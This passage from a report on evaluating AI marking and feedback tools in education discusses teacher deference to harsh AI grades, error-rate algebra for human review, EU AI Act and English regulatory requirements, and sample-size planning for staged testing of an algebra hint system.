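When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label, after adjustment for factors such as subject, county and experience. Before adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or about 14%, larger. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) concludes from this that teachers corrected lenient scores "just as readily" under both labels. The confidence interval is too wide to establish that, although a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient scores.

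The size of all four gaps matters more to an evaluator than the effect of the label. Even when teachers had a checklist and thought a colleague had given the harsh score, their grades were on average still almost half as far from the fair grade as that score was. For lenient scores, the gap was about 64% of the original error with the colleague label and 60% with the AI label. The suggested score may not explain all of this, because no group graded the same work without one. Some teachers may prefer to give a weak answer a score above 2.

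Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. The harsh AI label had its clearest effects among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

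The researchers think this happened because a harsh AI seemed more competent and responsible. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about these qualities only after the teachers had graded. The explanation also fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able in both situations.

The experiment has other limits. Each teacher saw one exercise in an online survey that took about seven minutes, and no student's grade depended on the answer. The AI score came with no explanation or record of accuracy. In real marking, with no checklist and many scripts to mark, teachers might rely on the suggestion more, or the uncertainty might make them think harder. The Michigan teaching assistants preferred a strict model because they feared missing cases where the model approved work that didn't deserve it, but reviewers can also miss cases where it marks work too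 harshly.

### Testing the reviewer and the system together

Williamson recommends monitoring human and AI contributions to marking in combination. To see why this is necessary, let *e* be the share of AI marks that are wrong, *c* the share of these that reviewers correct, and *d* the share of right marks that reviewers change to wrong ones. Then

error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *d*.

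Suppose reviewers become less alert when the system seldom makes mistakes:

| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks that are wrong | 10% | 4% |
| Wrong marks that reviewers correct | 50% | 30% |
| Right marks that reviewers spoil | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong marks after review | 7.7% | 5.7% |

In these invented figures, review improves the weaker system's marks but makes the better system's worse, because the better system's reviewers change more right marks to wrong ones than they correct. Something similar can happen in practice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. A test of human review therefore has to include right AI marks as well as wrong ones.

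An evaluator could compare four ways of marking the same scripts:

- The software marks alone.
- A person marks without seeing the software's mark.
- A person sees the software's mark first and then decides.
- A person marks first, then sees the software's mark and may change their own.

Several experts should agree on the right marks beforehand. Most of the software's marks should be right, and the wrong ones should include harsh and lenient errors of different sizes, especially near grade boundaries. Besides *c* and *d*, the evaluator should record how far each final mark is from the right one and how long each script takes. Time matters because marking is no more efficient if a person properly reviews every response, as Wonkhe notes from Ofqual's paper.

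The last arrangement also shows how strongly reviewers lean towards the suggestion, through a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final mark − first mark) / (software's mark − first mark).

A reviewer's reliance on the software can be measured on a scale from 0, if the reviewer ignores it, to 1, if the reviewer adopts its mark. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used a version of this measure with pathologists and found an average of 0.51, with greater reliance under time pressure. A high value is good when the software is right and bad when it is wrong, so the two cases need separate averages. The result under time pressure is also a reason to run the test at the pace of a normal marking season.

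If 20 markers each reviewed 50 scripts and 10% of the software's marks were wrong, there would be 100 errors to catch. That would measure the correction rate to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if some markers are much more alert than others. A university could repeat the test after training its markers. Megalokonomou told The Educator, in *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, that her team is developing a programme to show teachers when their judgement is likely to be wrong. Past scripts whose marks are already final are best for all these tests, because a planted error can't affect a student's grade.

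## Rules and staged procedures for release

No law yet requires a university to test its marking software and its reviewers together. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require companies to test software that marks work for grades, but it will not cover most hints and comments that students receive while practising. England's Department for Education has issued safety standards for AI products in schools, and a group of funders and research organisations has published a staged procedure that also covers learning. None of these documents sets a maximum error rate, so developers and evaluators must choose one themselves.

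### Which feedback systems the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 3(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in schools, universities and vocational training. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limits this category, which could otherwise cover almost any automated feedback, to summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a course. Marks given during the course also count if they contribute to the final grade. Under the draft, formative evaluation, whose purpose is to help students improve, does not make a system high-risk.

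The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives the same examples as the draft:

| System | Classification |
|---|---|
| Software that proposes grades for tests or quizzes that count | High-risk |
| Learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help the teacher decide grades | High-risk |
| Pronunciation tool that only the learner uses | Not high-risk |
| Language app that students choose to use and that leads to no certificate | Not high-risk |
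| Calculator that averages grades from earlier tests | Exempt |
| Tool that flags inconsistent marking for a person to investigate | Exempt |

The same feedback can change category when a teacher starts using it for grades (second row). The exemptions are for systems with a minor role in a decision, and they never apply to systems that profile students. OpRaise's idea of using AI as a second check on human marks may not qualify for an exemption, because its system would mark each essay itself, whereas the Commission's example is a tool that looks for changes in an examiner's own marking pattern.

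Under this interpretation, the Illinois grader would have been high-risk when it marked exams. The spiral checker, PyrEval and the Scratch tutor would not have been, although Azure lost 12 minutes because of the checker and the tutor missed most of the children's mistakes. The Commission's reason is that formative systems generally don't make final decisions about a student's education. That reason justifies lighter rules for a single hint, but it less clearly justifies them for months of practice with a tool like GPT Base, which didn't grade students but lowered their exam scores.

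The draft is also unclear about adaptive software. It lists steering students to remedial lessons as a use of a learning evaluation, but excludes systems that adjust the difficulty of material to a student's performance. A company whose software assigns students to remedial lessons could argue that the software is covered or that it is excluded.

### What the Act requires, and when

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", meaning they must choose their measures and pass marks before they see the results. Testing in real-world conditions is optional, which is a weakness because the Scratch tutor did much worse in a classroom than in its pilot.

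Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must declare in the instructions both the level and the measures used. The article specifies no figure or particular measure, so a company could declare 90% accuracy for a grader that passes 18% of wrong work or for one that fails 18% of right work. A university should ask for both error rates and for the mix of right and wrong answers in the test.

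Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased output influences later input. For example, a grader that retrained on answers it had accepted could treat wrong answers among them as examples of correct work.

The Act's human oversight rules, in Article 14 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), require providers to enable reviewers to understand a system's limits, monitor it and remain aware that people tend to rely on it too much. Awareness may not be enough, because the Greek teachers corrected AI's harsh scores less fully than a colleague's, even though they considered AI less fair. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many wrong marks reviewers correct.

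The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) lists a monitoring system among the duties that providers still have after release. For an automated grader, monitoring should include random checks of accepted answers and not rely on complaints. None of these duties concerns whether students learn from the feedback or stay motivated.

The high-risk duties for education were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. It explains that late technical standards and slow preparations in member states had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

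If a system follows a published standard, regulators will presume that it meets the requirements that standard covers. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Companies preparing marking systems now therefore have little official guidance on how accurate those systems must be.

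### England's product safety standards

England's standards apply to practice feedback as well as grading. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) is guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges, and officials expanded it in January 2026. Suppliers should test each product with a diverse and realistic range of users, including children if children will use it, and test new versions or models for safety before release. They also have to assess risks and provide a way to complain. Schools can use the standards to compare products, but suppliers are responsible for meeting them.

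The Department's standards cover wrong feedback through general expectations that a product should consistently perform as intended and should not express unjustified confidence, and that suppliers need robust evidence for their claims. The Department does not define an acceptable error rate, require separate figures for false acceptances and false rejections, or specify how much testing is "sufficient". In the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, researchers working with the Department ask for practical examples of what the standards mean, which suggests that suppliers need help interpreting them.

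The Department is more specific about learning. Products should start with hints, ask students to try a step themselves, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report when students ask the software to do the work for them. Suppliers should publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review dates, and experts should monitor the effects on learners.

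These rules would exclude a tool that gives answers on request, as GPT Base did. They don't require a supplier to show that students learn more. GPT Tutor followed a similar design and produced no clear gain on exams. Withholding solutions may also make wrong hints harder to notice, so a supplier that follows the standard should test whether students detect wrong hints before seeing the solution.

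The standards on learning are for products that students use directly. The Department gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including tutors and personalised learning but not marking and feedback tools, which have their own category. A supplier of automated comments could easily conclude that the standards don't apply to its product.

The rules on motivation mainly concern how a product might exploit it. Suppliers should not use flattery, guilt or fear to keep students working, and they should set time limits. They don't have to check whether students stay interested or give up more easily after using the product.

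The Center for Assessment (2025), a US non-profit, offers teachers ten criteria, drawing on research into effective feedback, for judging whether AI feedback supports learning. The criteria can help a teacher reject a poor product, but students could still learn little from a product that meets all ten.

### The four levels of evaluation

The staged procedure originated at the Agency Fund, a philanthropic funder. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and four colleagues, proposed it for AI products in areas such as health, farming and education. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* credits it to the Agency Fund, the Center for Global Development (a think tank) and J-PAL (a research network known for randomised trials). IDinsight, a research organisation, later joined the project. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*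 (2026) summarises the current version, which 30 experts worked on, and recommends a minimum evaluation at each level.

| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | 30 to 50 test cases, expert review, a safety measure and pass marks set before release |
| Product | Do people use it and come back? | Automatic records of first and repeated use |
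| User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | One measure of behaviour, a short survey and one early sign of harm |
| Impact | Does it improve outcomes such as learning? | A comparison group, one or a few fixed versions, and cost data |

Testing the model before running a trial saves money. The test takes far less time, and a tutor that often makes mistakes or that nobody opens is unlikely to improve learning. Abrol and colleagues therefore advise funders not to demand impact evaluations too early.

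The order is also risky for feedback systems, because developers try to increase use at the second level before they look for harm at the third. A developer who keeps whichever version students use most could choose one that is lenient or one that gives answers, as GPT Base did. It would be safer to start looking for early signs of harm in the first lesson.

Abrol and colleagues' education example is Letrus, a platform that gives students personalised feedback on essays. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted it alongside a randomised trial by Bruno Ferman, Flavio Riva and Lycia Silva e Lima. Students who used it wrote more essays, had more individual contact with teachers and scored higher on national writing tests than those who did not. The state then expanded Letrus to all its schools, and six other states now use it.

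Letrus is a good example of a learning trial before expansion, but Abrol and colleagues don't give an error rate for its comments or describe tests at the first three levels. The trial also can't separate the effect of the comments from that of the extra contact with teachers. The partners' fuller example, in the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, is an advice service for farmers whose randomised trials are still under way.

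### One hint system through the four stages

Suppose a company wants to offer algebra hints to 20,000 pupils aged 13, each of whom will ask for about 20 hints a week. It calls a hint harmful if following it would lead to a wrong answer, a false rule or a needless change to correct work. At a 2% rate, pupils would receive 8,000 harmful hints a week. If the errors were spread at random, a third of pupils would get at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). The company decides that 2% is too high and sets these rules before testing:

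| Stage | What the company measures | Result that stops release | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Harmful hints on past pupils' work | More than 12 harmful hints | 1,000 hints |
| Product | Harmful hints in supervised lessons, and how often pupils who are stuck ask for help | More than 1.2% harmful, or fewer than half of stuck pupils asking | 1,900 hints from 190 pupils |
| User | What pupils do after planted wrong hints, and whether they skip more problems once hints are gone | Pupils follow more than half of the wrong hints, or clearly skip more than pupils who had none | 200 planted errors, plus a comparison group |
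| Impact | Scores on new questions some weeks later, without help, and interest in the subject | The trial can't rule out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations in scores | 780 pupils |

The limits are judgements, and another company might reasonably choose stricter ones. The sample sizes follow from the limits. If a share *p* of hints is harmful, the chance of finding at least one in *n* hints is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

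If 2% of a system's hints are faulty, a test needs 149 hints to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty hint. The playbook's minimum of 30 to 50 test cases gives a chance of only 45% to 64%. But a test should also let good systems pass, and requiring no faulty hints among 149 would stop most systems in which only 1% of hints are faulty.

| Test | Result needed to pass | Chance that a system with 2% harmful hints passes | Chance that a system with 1% passes |
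|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hints | None harmful | 36% | 61% |
| 149 hints | None harmful | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 hints | At most 12 harmful | 4% | 79% |

About 150 hints are enough to detect a 2% rate of harmful hints, but the company needs about 1,000 to distinguish it reliably from a 1% rate. Two teachers should read every hint independently, because a single reader who missed a fifth of the harmful ones would measure a 2% rate as 1.6%. The sample should include hints on correct work and on work that uses unusual methods, with results reported separately for each.

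In the product stage, several hints come from each pupil, and errors tend to cluster because some pupils use methods that the system handles badly. The sample then has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of hints per pupil and *r* is the correlation between errors for the same pupil. With ten hints each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,900 hints provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The limit on low use has a different purpose. Unused hints do little harm, but there is no point in running a learning trial if most pupils ignore them.

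If 1% of hints are harmful, even 1,900 hints would include only about 19 harmful ones, too few to measure how pupils react. The company therefore plants errors in the user stage. With 200 planted errors, it can estimate the share that pupils follow to within about seven percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if each pupil sees several.

In the impact stage, the company randomly assigns 390 pupils to the hints and 390 to their usual practice. The limit of 0.2 standard deviations is close to the loss that GPT Base caused in Turkey. If the hints make no difference, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of ruling out such a loss. Assigning whole classes would prevent pupils from sharing hints with the comparison group, but with 25 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, the trial would need about 2,650 pupils. Passing shows only that a large loss is unlikely,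 so the company would need to find a gain before claiming that the hints help.

### Testing when models change every few months

Many developers would object that this procedure is too slow. The trial could take a school year, by which time the company might have changed its model twice. Even the small Scratch tutor study had this problem, because Google changed the tutor's model in the few weeks between the pilot and the lessons. If the hints work, the wait also deprives pupils of useful help.

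Repeatable tests answer part of the objection. Once the company has 1,000 examples of pupils' work, it can run any new model on them in hours. If two teachers each read all the results and took 38 seconds per hint, as Pardos and Bhandari's raters did, they would need about 21 hours in total, though hints on pupils' own work would probably take longer. Software can speed up the reading. *Auto-Evaluation* (2025) describes an automated agent that checks the accuracy, quality and safety of lessons written by Aila, an AI assistant for teachers.

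An automated judge needs its own test, with enough harmful hints to show whether it catches them. Developers may adjust a system until it does well on familiar examples, so the company should keep some examples hidden from them and regularly add new ones from classrooms.

A phased release limits the damage from errors that the tests miss. If the company starts with 200 pupils, a 2% rate of harmful hints means 80 a week instead of 8,000. The company can also choose at random which schools start first and compare learning there with learning in the schools still waiting. It should involve evaluation specialists early, as the UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* recommends, because it can't create a comparison group once every school has the product.

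After release, the company could read 150 randomly chosen hints a week and investigate whenever five or more are harmful. If the true rate of harmful hints is 1%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If an update raised the rate to 4%, the company would have about a 70% chance of noticing in the first week and over 90% within two. Reading 150 hints takes about an hour and a half, which most companies can manage, but it detects only wrong hints. Correct hints can also make pupils dependent on them, and the full effect on exams may take about two years to appear, as in the Chinese study, so some schools should remain in the comparison group for as long as is practical.

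The objection is a good argument against repeating the full trial for every new model, but not against running one at all. A trial tests a way of helping pupils as well as a particular model, so some of its results should still apply after an update. If only the model changes, the company can repeat the model test and check a sample of hints in class. If pupils see something different, such as longer replies or a spoken voice, it should also repeat the user stage. The company needs to run a new learning trial if the system starts giving answers instead of hints, or if it offers the system to much younger pupils.
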